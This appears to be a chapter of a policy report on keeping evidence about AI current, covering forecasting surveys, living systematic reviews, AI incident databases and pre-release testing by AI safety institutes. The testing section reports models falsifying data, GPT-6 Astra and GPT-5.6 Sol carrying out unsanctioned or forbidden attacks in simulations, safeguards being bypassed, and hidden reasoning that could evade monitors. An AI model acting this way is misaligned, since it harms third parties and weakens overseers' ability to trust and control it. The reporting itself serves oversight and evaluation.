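Surveys can fall behind events even at this frequency. In the same wave, experts were asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Forecasters can also miss their own publication schedules. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, intends to revise its timelines regularly, but its *Q2.5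 2026 timelines update* (2026) came out late because other publications took priority. Its forecast dates had barely changed, though the project was somewhat more confident in them because its model and evidence had improved.

### AI tools for scanning and forecasting

In a mid-2025 survey for the World Economic Forum and OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), two-thirds of 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries said they used AI in their work. Of those, 69% used it to analyse or group trends and 60% for horizon scanning. The most commonly named benefit was saving time, although one estimate in the report puts the saving at only 10% to 15%, with careful checking still needed.

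Respondents' most common complaint about AI, made by 30%, was that its output was unreliable or shallow. They also found it poor at spotting unlikely events and dependent on English-language, Western and historical material. These are serious weaknesses in a scanning tool, because early signs of change are by definition scarce in existing text. AI is probably safer for removing duplicates and summarising long documents than for deciding what to discard. Only 27% of the organisations using it had formal ethical guidelines, and public bodies often can't put confidential papers into it.

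AI forecasting has improved much faster than that survey suggests. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of its best human forecasters with a team of the best AI systems on the same live questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the AI team's score relative to the human team's, with zero meaning a tie.

| Period | AI team's score against the human team |
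|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten humans individually beat every AI system. A team of all 274 systems did much worse than the top ten, at −12.08, so a body has to choose its system carefully.

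The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar result on its own test, ForecastBench. Early in 2026, it projected in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that AI would match superforecasters in November. By July, it judged in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems probably already had. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, replied that the comparison used answers collected from superforecasters in 2024, when they worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. It also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they see. Dominus (2026) tested for copying in *The Copier Line* and found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had clearly beaten the market price shown to them.

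The Metaculus results are stronger evidence because both teams faced the same new questions. Tests on past events are much less trustworthy, since a model may already know the outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's research, cites a study in which models told to pretend they did not know an answer had a 52% gap in their Brier scores. It also cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from an older AI model made human forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate.

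Cheap AI forecasts are most useful to an assessment body on questions for which it could never have afforded a human panel. Alexander estimates that hiring superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. An AI system can answer a hundred questions every week, and staff can look into any forecast that has changed by more than an agreed amount. The body should record the date of each forecast. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts from three AI systems with those from its expert survey and the Metaculus community. The AI forecasts dated from 16 June to 27 July and the community's from 11 August, so some of the differences may only reflect later news.

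AI systems are weaker at forecasting conditional questions, the kind policymakers care about most, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. Alexander reports that they did significantly worse on these questions about a year ago, and that the experts he spoke to still rate them below top superforecasters on them. AI systems have also underestimated AI progress, as people have. Until these forecasts become more accurate, a body should keep testing the models even when people or AI systems predict slow progress.

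## Keeping an evidence review up to date

Reviewers begin a systematic review with a protocol, which defines the question, the databases they will search and the kinds of study they will accept. Normally two people screen the search results separately, extract data from the studies that qualify and judge whether each study's design could have biased its result. If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers combine the results in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise studies count for more. This procedure makes it hard to pick only the studies that support a favourite conclusion, but it takes so long that many reviewers never repeat it.

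In *Living Systematic Reviews* (2014), Julian Elliott and colleagues proposed keeping reviews online and adding new research as it appears. Elliott, Synnot and colleagues (2017), in *Living systematic review*, defined a living review as one that is "continually updated, incorporating relevant new evidence as it becomes available". A living review uses the same methods as an ordinary one, but the reviewers commit in advance to how often they will search and when they will add what they find.

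### Starting, updating and stopping

Cochrane (2019) sets three conditions that a question must meet to justify starting a living review. The answer must matter to a decision, the existing evidence must be uncertain, and studies that could change the conclusions must be on the way. The effect of AI on young people's jobs meets all three. The question of whether the newest model can break into a company's network does not suit a living review, because each new model makes the old studies less relevant, so the evidence does not build up. A body should answer that question by testing. The publisher F1000Research requires authors to justify the living method before it accepts such a review, according to its *How to Publish* page, and a body could ask the same of its staff.

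Cochrane's living review teams search the main research databases and trial registries every month, and other sources, such as conference proceedings, every three to six months. A team can search more often while a field is moving fast. *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19*, a 2020 protocol, called for weekly searches and had a steering committee decide each month whether weekly searches were still necessary. The same approach would suit AI, where a burst of papers often follows a major release.

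The amount of work varies widely between reviews. Millard, Synnot and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews*, followed six early living reviews, each maintained by two to four authors. The teams screened 3 to 300 records a month, which took them from five minutes to 32 hours. Specialist librarians spent up to another six hours a month. A body can estimate its own workload before it starts. If two people each spend a minute on each of 300 records a month, screening takes ten hours of staff time, not counting the time to read full papers.

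After each search, the authors have to decide whether to publish a new version. Cochrane distinguishes three outcomes.

| Result of the search | What the authors do | What they tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| No new studies | Leave the review as it is | The new search date, and that the conclusions are up to date |
| New studies that are unlikely to change the conclusions | Hold them for a later version, once the editors agree | How many studies are waiting, with links |
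| New studies that are likely to change the conclusions | Write a full update and keep searching meanwhile | That an update is coming, and when |

Authors who expect many new studies can instead publish on a fixed schedule, such as every four months. The rule in the table saves work but requires authors to judge what counts as a change. Researchers have not agreed on a numerical threshold, so Cochrane suggests checking whether the direction of the effect has changed, whether the evidence has become more or less certain, and whether a serious new harm has appeared. Authors should write down their rule before they see the results.

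Publishers identify versions in different ways. Cochrane gives each version its own DOI, a permanent identifier for an online document, while the *BMJ* keeps the same DOI for all of them and adds a note with the update number. F1000 puts the version number in the title. For a government report, it is probably safest to have one link that always leads to the newest version and a permanent link to each version, so that a minister's speech from March still points to the March version. Every citation should also give the search date.

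The protocol should specify when the review will stop. The obvious reasons to stop are the reverse of the conditions for starting: the question no longer matters, the answer has become reasonably certain, or nobody is doing new research. Cochrane recommends checking these once a year. The *BMJ* sets a limit of two years, after which editors and authors have to decide whether to continue. The advantage of a fixed end date is that someone must choose to keep funding the work.

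### Why repeated analysis produces false positives

If a new tool has no effect, a researcher who tests it once at the usual 5% threshold has a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. A living review repeats the test at every update, which raises the chance of a false positive. If the same amount of new data arrives before each analysis, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14% after five analyses, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. With independent tests it would reach 40% after ten, but here it rises more slowly because each analysis reuses all the earlier data.

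Borm and Donders (2009), in *Updating meta-analyses leads to larger type I errors than publication bias*, estimated from simulations that updating a meta-analysis generally multiplies the false-positive rate by two to five. Their rule of thumb for correcting this is to multiply the p-value (the probability of a result at least this large if there were no effect) by a factor that depends on the number of updates. The result is robust if the product is still below the significance threshold.

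| Number of updates | Multiply the p-value by | Largest p-value that passes at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 4 | 0.0125 |
| Up to 10 | 6 | 0.0083 |
| Up to 15 | 8 | 0.0063 |
| Up to 22 | 10 | 0.005 |

Suppose a review of whether AI assistants help call-centre staff resolve more complaints is updated every quarter for two years. At the eighth update, the combined studies favour AI with a p-value of 0.02, which would count as statistically significant in an ordinary review. Multiplying by six to correct for repeated testing raises it to 0.12, so the review should report the estimate but say that chance could still explain it.

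*Living Systematic Reviews* (Simmonds, Salanti and colleagues, 2017), a statistical paper in the same series as Elliott's, compares four more exact corrections. Three come from medical trials in which researchers look at the results before the trial ends and divide the 5% error rate among the looks. With five equally spaced looks, Pocock's common scheme requires a p-value below about 0.016 every time. O'Brien and Fleming's scheme requires an extremely small p-value at the first look and relaxes the threshold to about 0.04 at the last. The fourth correction, based on the law of the iterated logarithm, shrinks the test statistic so that the error rate stays at 5% however many updates follow.

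Simmonds and colleagues applied all four to 23 trials of a treatment for bleeding ulcers, adding one trial at a time.

| Method | Trials needed for a conclusive result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary meta-analysis | 4 |
| Trial sequential analysis | 10 |
| Sequential meta-analysis | 11 |
| Shuster method and law of the iterated logarithm | 16 or 17 |

All 23 trials together suggest that the treatment halves the risk, so the ordinary analysis was right and the corrections delayed the right answer by between 6 and 13 trials. Such delays are the downside of guarding against early results that are flukes. Trial sequential analysis and sequential meta-analysis also estimate how much data would settle the question. Unlike the other two methods, they therefore let authors see when a worthwhile effect has become unlikely and stop.

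Simmonds and colleagues think ordinary meta-analysis is enough if a review only summarises the current evidence, but advise more caution if people will use it to make decisions. An assessment body's reviews usually serve both purposes. The body could publish the ordinary estimate and its range at every update, and apply a correction before it announces that an effect exists.

### What happened during COVID-19

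The COVID-19 pandemic was the largest test of living reviews so far. Some living guidelines, which turn such reviews into advice for doctors, were updated often. In 2020 a national taskforce in Australia updated its treatment guidelines every week. It had public funding, a dedicated evidence team and panels of clinicians to agree the recommendations. The World Health Organization published twelve versions of its guideline on COVID-19 drugs between September 2020 and September 2022, about one every two months. Most versions dealt with only one or a few drugs and left the other recommendations unchanged, which kept each round of expert review small.

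Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, found 97 COVID-19 reviews described as living by November 2022, but only 35% had been updated even once. The low figure isn't explained by reviews being too new, because authors had updated only seven of the 22 from the first half of 2021, which by then were more than a year old. They had updated seven of the nine from the first half of 2020. A few teams publish far more often than the rest. *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews* surveyed 76 living reviews on all subjects and counted 279 publications, an average of almost four per review but a median of two.

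Cochrane, which wrote the guidance, did somewhat better. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined the organisation's 25 living reviews on the disease as they stood in June 2023. Review authors had never updated 13 of them, had updated eight once and four more than once. They had promised new versions of six reviews every four to six months, and kept to that schedule for one.

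The lag was also long, with a median of 152 days from search to publication. The reviews that were updated took a median of 410 days to get an update. With a lag of 5 months and an interval of 13.5 months, the formula for evidence age gives a mean of nearly 12 months, compared with 9 months for an annual report with a three-month lag. This comparison of medians is rough, but it is a good reason to check a review's publication record before trusting the word "living" in its title.

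De Silva and colleagues also checked 16 of the reviews against the list of trials kept for the Australian guidelines. Of 241 trials that seemed to qualify, the reviews had dealt with 118 and listed four as awaiting assessment. The other 119 were missing. Most of these came out after the review's latest version, but 49, with more than 14,000 participants, came out while the review was with the editors.

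#### Why the updates stopped

The editors caused much of the delay. Of 19 versions submitted before October 2021, 18 were published within three months. None of the 13 submitted later were, and ten took more than six months. Cochrane was reorganising its editorial work at the time. One author told De Silva's team that a review would be up to date when submitted but out of date by the time it was published, when the authors were already working on the next update.

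Authors also ran out of money and enthusiasm. Clinicians went back to their normal jobs, and teams reviewing diagnostic tests screened more and more poor studies without learning anything new. The team behind Heron's guide, which was reviewing infections without symptoms, had 89 records to screen in March 2020 and 4,213 in February 2021. Its core group of seven could not keep up, so it recruited twenty volunteers with review experience, who each promised at least three hours a month. Training them and checking their work also took time.

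Many authors believed their conclusions still held despite the missing trials. They may have been right, but readers could not tell. If authors publish only when the conclusions change, a long silence can mean either that nothing has changed or that the team has stopped working on the review. Of the 20 reviews still officially living, only one, on the drug Paxlovid, let readers see studies found after publication, through a public spreadsheet. A monthly line with the last search date and the number of studies waiting would take very little effort and solve most of this problem.

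*Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews*, a survey protocol, gives outsiders a useful test of whether a review is still living. A review loses that status if no update appears within three times the planned interval. A review planned for quarterly updates would therefore lose it after nine months without one, even if its title still says "living".

Evidence reviews can be kept up to date, and the updates can be worth having. In *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review*, Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues describe a Cochrane review with monthly searches and three full updates in two years. Of the 12 COVID-19 reviews that Cochrane authors updated, six had changed conclusions in the latest version, two did not, and four did not make clear whether the conclusions had changed. In earlier studies of Cochrane updates, conclusions changed in only 3%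 to 9%. Part of the difference must come from the rule that authors should update when they expect a change, which is a reason to use the rule.

### How much of the work AI can do

AI tools might reduce the work that wore these teams down. *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* (2026), in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, reviews 24 studies that used or developed such tools. Of the 34 tools in these studies, 12 worked on their own and 22 needed a person at important stages. Twenty could extract data or assess bias, 18 could search for studies or screen them, and 10 could help with the analysis (some did several of these). Only one, RobotReviewer LIVE, could help publish an update.

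The main result is a mean recall of 96%. Recall is the share of relevant studies that a tool finds, so a tool with this score would miss two out of 50. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimated 13% risk that a person who screens abstracts alone will wrongly exclude a relevant study. A recall of 96% seems excellent beside that figure, but the two come from different tests, and the average leaves out a good deal.

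This figure comes from nine of the 24 studies. The reviewers weighted each study equally regardless of size and used the midpoint where a study reported a range. They excluded teams that did not document their use of AI, and teams whose tool failed may have been less likely to document their use.

Recall has to be read alongside precision, the share of the records a tool selects that are relevant, because a tool that selects everything has perfect recall but saves no work. Across eight studies, precision ranged from 0.2% to 100%. In the study with the lowest precision, the tool found every relevant paper, but a person would have to read 500 selected records to find each one. Only two studies reported time saved. In one, the tool cut screening time per abstract by 46%, and the other estimated savings of 2 to 13 hours.

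None of these measures shows whether a missed study would have changed a review's conclusions. Missing eight of 200 small surveys could do little harm, but a review could reach the wrong answer if it missed the largest of five trials.

The evidence is also old for a subject that changes this quickly. The search ended on 2 April 2025, at least nine months before publication, and the language models the review names are GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus. By autumn 2026, OpenAI was releasing versions of GPT-6. Current models are probably much better at extracting data and drafting updates, but this review cannot show by how much. The plan was for monthly searches and a final update in April 2026.

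More capable models will not remove the delays that people cause. In Cochrane's COVID-19 reviews, the longest delays came while editors and peer reviewers had the manuscript. A body that automates screening but still takes five months to approve a text will reduce its staff's work, but its evidence will be nearly as old when published.

#### Who is responsible for the result

In November 2025 Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish evidence reviews, took a joint position on the use of AI. The statement by Flemyng and colleagues holds review authors responsible for everything in their review, including the decision to use AI. They may use it if they can show that it will not compromise the quality of the work, and a person must oversee it.

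Authors have to report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study qualifies, how biased it is or how certain the evidence is, but not AI used only to correct spelling. They must name the tool, its version and the dates of use, explain what it did and why they thought it sound, and disclose any interest they have in it. If nobody has tested the tool on similar material, they may need to test it on a sample of their own first.

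The statement is clearer about responsibility than about oversight. Someone who approves 300 AI decisions in ten minutes is not really overseeing them. A person can check the AI's work by screening a random sample of the records it rejected. If a sample of 300 contains no relevant studies, the true share among the rejected records is probably below 1%. But if the AI rejected 10,000 records, 1% would be 100 relevant studies, which could be too many to miss.

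### When the research is about AI

Living reviews are easier in medicine because researchers register trials before they start, so reviewers know which results to expect and can notice when one never appears. Medical databases also label randomised trials, which lets software find them. AI research has much less of this infrastructure. Many studies first appear as preprints, papers posted before peer review, and much of the evidence about leading models comes from the companies that sell them.

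Reviewers can manage preprints by keeping track of their versions. At each update, Heron and colleagues checked whether a journal had since published each preprint, extracted the data again if the content had changed, and made sure they had not counted both versions. Reviewers of AI research need the same routine for papers that are revised outside a journal. Otherwise, a careless reviewer could count two versions of the payroll study of young American workers as two studies that agree.

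Missing results are a harder problem. If a company runs ten tests and publishes only the four that went well, a living review will rely on a biased sample however often it is updated. Statistical corrections for repeated analysis don't remove this bias. Reviewers can at least group studies by who paid for them and check whether the independent ones report smaller effects.

Studies' methods vary so much that an average of their results is often meaningless. Heron's team had expected studies of infections without symptoms to agree more as evidence accumulated, but the studies agreed less. In the last two versions of its review, the team stopped giving a single figure and instead reported the spread of results and a range for what a future study might find. Reviews of AI should often do the same, because averaging a measured gain from AI in writing advertisements with one in debugging software,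 for example, does not give a useful figure.

Researchers could reduce the variation by agreeing on methods beforehand. In *Prospective, collaborative approaches to meta-analysis*, Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues (2026) describe meta-analyses that teams plan before the studies are finished, and note that many of the techniques still work when some of the evidence already exists. For example, several universities studying AI in schools could agree to use the same exam and follow-up period, even if each chose its own AI tutor.

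#### Evidence about models that people no longer use

In July 2025 METR, the group that measures time horizons, published a randomised trial of 16 experienced software developers working on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use, and tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, between February and June. Anthropic had released its Claude 4 models in May, so the results were for an older generation of models by the time METR published them.

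Medical reviewers face a milder form of this problem when a drug loses its licence. Cochrane tells them to decide in the protocol whether and how to keep "legacy" evidence about that drug. In a review of AI, most of the evidence will be legacy evidence within a year, so reviewers need to record enough detail for readers to judge each study's relevance. The position statement's requirement to report a tool's name, version and date of use is a good start, and it works equally well for a model being studied.

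| What to record | Example: METR's trial |
|---|---|
| Model and product | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, in the code editor Cursor |
| Dates of testing | February to June 2025 |
| People and tasks | 16 experienced developers, 246 tasks |
| Comparison | The same developers without AI |
| Result | 19% longer with AI |
| Date of publication | July 2025 |
| Newer model by then | Claude 4, from May 2025 |

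For tests without human participants, reviewers should also record the exact version identifier, the settings, any tools the model could use, whether its safeguards were on, and the version of the test. The revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the correction to FrontierMath showed that a product name and a month are not enough. Researchers should also keep the tasks and the model's full answers, because nobody can rerun the test once the developer has completely withdrawn the model.

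The record also prevents a statistical mistake. Suppose four studies found that an old model saved workers 10% of their time, and a fifth, equally precise, finds that a new model saves them 40%. A routine update would average all five and report 16%, which is wrong for both models. The new study should start a new row, and reviewers should combine results only within a generation of models. Each row will then have fewer studies and a less certain estimate, but pooling across generations would only hide that uncertainty.

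A finding that an old model can do something usually holds for its successors, because developers seldom release a flagship that is less capable overall. The May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was one exception, and developers can also add safeguards that block an ability. A finding that a model cannot do something goes out of date much sooner, as with the AI100 panel's 2021 list of unsolved challenges. Reviewers should date these negative findings and check them first at each update.

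Findings about people stay relevant longer than findings about models. Developers in METR's study expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. That slowdown may be a poor guide to the effect of current models. The developers' misjudgment still matters to a body considering a survey that asks workers how much time AI saves them, because newer models don't make people better at timing themselves.

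When a decision is important, a small bridging study can settle whether old evidence still applies. Researchers repeat perhaps 30 of the original tasks with a current model and the original scoring. The larger study remains usable if the new result is close to the old one, but a large difference means a new study is needed. The bridging study costs a fraction of what it would cost to repeat the larger one.

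### Living databases of AI risks and incidents

Several groups already maintain public catalogues of evidence on AI, which they update without waiting for a new edition. The catalogues don't weigh the evidence as a systematic review does, and the groups differ in how they keep them current.

The AI Risk Repository, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects risks described in other people's reports and papers. It opened in August 2024 with 777 entries from 43 documents. By April 2025 it had about 1,600 entries from 65 documents, and by December 2025 it had more than 1,700 from 74. Gaps of several months between versions are acceptable here, because new ways of classifying risk do not appear every week. The repository counts descriptions, so two papers that describe the same danger differently can produce two entries. The count roughly doubled in the first eight months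 because more documents were included, and the increase does not measure a change in how dangerous AI is.

Incident databases have to be updated faster. The AI Incident Database, public since November 2020, accepts reports from anyone, and editors check them and group those about the same event. The OECD's monitor, launched in late 2023, uses software to find incidents in news from around the world. Both add cases continuously. Editors can reject mistaken reports, but they limit how many cases the database can take in. Software can process thousands of articles but may misread them. Neither database will include an incident that a company keeps quiet and no journalist discovers. Their totals measure different things, so a review should not add them together or switch between them partway through a trend.

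Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reported 233 cases in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. Part of the rise probably reflects more harm, since many more people were using AI, and part reflects more press coverage and more people submitting reports. The database does not show how much each contributed. Dividing the number of cases by the number of AI users would help account for wider use, if companies published comparable user figures.

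Late reports also distort comparisons between years. People go on submitting cases long after the event, so the 2024 total keeps growing during 2025 and 2026, and the latest year always looks too low. A fair comparison uses totals taken equally long after each year ended, such as the 2025 total as it stood on 1 March 2026 and the 2024 total as it stood on 1 March 2025. This requires saved copies of the database from both dates. A body that relies on incident counts should download a copy every month, starting before it needs to compare years.

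## Testing a model before it is released

Before a model is released, there are usually no published outside studies of it for a review to collect. An AI safety institute such as the UK's can produce evidence itself by getting access to the model shortly before launch, running tests it has prepared in advance and reporting the results. This evidence is more current than a review of published studies, but the tests have to fit into the time left before the release, which can be a few days.

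### Who tests, and under what agreements

The UK opened its institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and cannot block a release. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Gizmodo describes CAISI as the federal government's main AI testing unit.

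Both depend on voluntary agreements with developers. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* records that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover tests before and after release, and the companies may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI since 2024 and renegotiated their terms, so all five leading American developers now take part. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft also announced a similar agreement with the UK institute.

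A standing agreement saves time because lawyers can settle confidentiality and security before there is a model to test. Without one, a body may not get access until after the release. The European Commission confirmed on 1 June 2026 that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Claude Mythos, PPC Land reports. Anthropic had launched the model in April.

### From handover to publication

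Once an agreement is in place, the developer must decide which version of the model to hand over. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the versions given to SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. (A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards.) SecureBio received a pre-release version, a "helpful-only" version that rarely refuses requests, and two configurations with safeguards. Testing the helpful-only version shows what someone could do after getting past the safeguards, while testing the configurations with safeguards shows how well those safeguards work. In SecureBio's test, the safeguarded model refused 83% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95% of the harmless ones.

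Next, the testers choose their tests. Reusing a test lets them compare the model with earlier ones, but a new danger may need a new test. The UK institute wrote one for GPT-6 Astra because AI systems had recently attacked real organisations while working on hacking exercises. It tested for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people install.

Testers also have to keep the model from doing real damage during tests. Irregular, a security company, ran its hacking tests of Astra on isolated systems without access to the public internet. The UK's AI Security Institute simulated everything (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Other language models simulated the computers and people that Astra interacted with.

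A model can fail a test because it refused, lacked a tool or stopped too early, so testers try to draw out its full ability, which is called elicitation. They give it software tools, rewrite the instructions, allow several attempts and sometimes let many copies work together. OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 helper agents in its longest hacking tests. On one set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, or 90% if refusals counted as correct answers. OpenAI's warning level was 80%, so Astra exceeded it only when refusals counted as correct. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is sensible when the aim is to avoid underestimating a danger. It also treats all its results as a lower limit on ability, since better prompting or longer runs could reveal more.

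Testers usually report to the developer first so that it can fix problems before launch. A government institute also briefs its own government. If the model has found security flaws in other companies' software, those companies need to know before the public does. Irregular and OpenAI were still making these disclosures when the card came out.

Publication often takes longer than the test. Astra's card contained short summaries of the outside tests when OpenAI released the model on 3 September. The UK institute published its account of the supply-chain tests 25 days later, one day before OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol. It reported that Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, a comparison missing from the card's summary. In OpenAI's own test of a similar temptation, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a forbidden target in 55% of runs and Astra never did. The scenarios differed,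 so both results can be right, but anyone who read only the card at launch would have thought Astra was an improvement on this point.

Cards also change after launch. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test because it had set up the test wrongly. An assessment body that cites a card should give the date of the version it used.

### How much time testers get

Developers seldom publish how long outside tests lasted. Astra's card gives the length of only one of the outside tests it describes. In that test, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI, had three days with the model and could read its reasoning for two of them.

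Three days was enough for Apollo to run Astra 30,000 times on one simulated research task. Astra falsified data in 17 of the 10,000 ordinary runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in none of the 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm false data would cause. Apollo still concluded, partly because the testing window was short, that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, meaning whether it reliably does what its developers intend. More computing power allows more runs, but people still need time to read the results, question them and design a better test.

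The table covers five models from 2026 and gives times where they are known. The entry for GPT-5.5 comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and the entry for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the UK institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI published that model's card before the general release.

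| Model | Tester | Time | Access or type of test | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Three days | Near-final version, with reasoning visible for two days | Summary in the card |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AI Security Institute | "Limited", with no figure | Cyber safeguards off for the supply-chain tests | Summary in the card, own account 25 days after launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | No figure | Versions with and without safeguards | Summary in the card |
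| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AI Security Institute | – | Cyber safeguards off | Report two weeks after the card |
| GPT-5.6 | UK AI Security Institute | Found a way past the safeguards within hours | Safeguards on | System card before general release |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AI Security Institute | – | Hacking tasks, simulated attacks and safeguards | Evaluation by the institute |
| Claude Mythos Preview | UK AI Security Institute | – | Hacking tests | Results cited in the GPT-5.5 evaluation |

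Anyone who relies on these tests needs the missing testing times, because finding no serious problem in three days is much weaker evidence than finding none in three weeks. Institutes could state the number of working days, the number of staff and the date access began without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

### The American framework of June 2026

On paper, the United States has offered a longer window. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for examining the most capable models before release.

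Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes the order's main steps. Agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model meets the threshold after consulting other officials. Developers can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, with protections for their trade secrets. The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit.

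The review period lasts at most 30 days, and TechTarget reports that an earlier draft allowed 90. The period ends when the developer releases the model to "trusted partners", selected organisations that get it early, so the public launch may come later. Even so, 30 days is long compared with current release schedules. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol 26 days after GPT-6 Astra, so full 30-day reviews of both would have overlapped.

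The administration briefed some companies on the framework in early August but told them it would not publish the document. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep control of the software, and does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" abilities that a covered model must have. Excluding open models is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a developer cannot recall or repair every copy that people have downloaded. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports concern that companies outside the briefings may not volunteer because they know too little about the process.

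The White House's framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued four federal agencies for information (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*). The government released 132 pages that month, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". In early November the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

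Other assessment bodies therefore cannot tell which models the government examined, against what standard or for how long. They may not see the results either. In June, Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. An unpublished test can still help the developer and the government, but a scientific panel cannot use it as evidence.

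### What makes a short test possible

An institute that starts preparing only when a model arrives will probably have no time left to test it. Shared software removes much of the preparation. In May 2024, the UK institute released Inspect, a free toolkit for testing language models. An Inspect test has three main parts: a set of tasks, a procedure for putting them to the model and a rule for scoring the answers. Testers can switch to another model without rewriting the tasks, and another institute can run the same test and compare results. Petri, which the UK institute used for its simulated supply-chain attacks, works with Inspect. However, a faulty scoring rule in shared software could give several institutes the same wrong result.

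The tasks need to be ready too, and at least some should be private. OpenAI found that Astra had solved one hacking problem by recalling a different, published flaw from its training. To reduce this effect, OpenAI built a second set of problems from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Such a set needs regular replacement, which an institute can do between launches.

Staff are harder to keep ready. If all the specialists are busy with long studies, an institute has to either miss a launch or interrupt the studies. It can use a rota to keep some testers free for launches and have them maintain task sets the rest of the time. It also has to leave some models out of full testing. Since many releases change little, it could use a short screening test to decide which ones to run through the full set of tasks.

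Institutes can also divide the work. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in December 2025. In a joint exercise on AI agents in 2025, Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's led those on cybersecurity. Members also ran tests in their own languages, which one institute would struggle to cover alone.

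That exercise was meant to improve methods and had no launch deadline. Governments could divide a pre-release test in the same way only if the developer let several of them see the unreleased model, or at least one another's results. The American framework may not help, since it was unclear in August whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

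### What a short window misses

Some dangerous tasks take a model longer than testers can wait. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser without human help. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then found that this copy lacked some of the normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. A tester who stopped the run after a day would have recorded a failure. Even with three days, a tester would have had time for little else on that computer. Running tests in parallel helps, but only if people are available to notice problems such as the missing protections.

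The UK institute ran short of time when testing whether Astra could avoid the systems that monitor it. It completed four tests that did not require the model to act over many steps. In one, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take people about 31 minutes, without writing out any reasoning. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the equivalent figure was under four minutes. This matters because monitors often read a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct. The institute could not finish the multi-step tests, so it made no claim about whether Astra would escape monitoring in practice.

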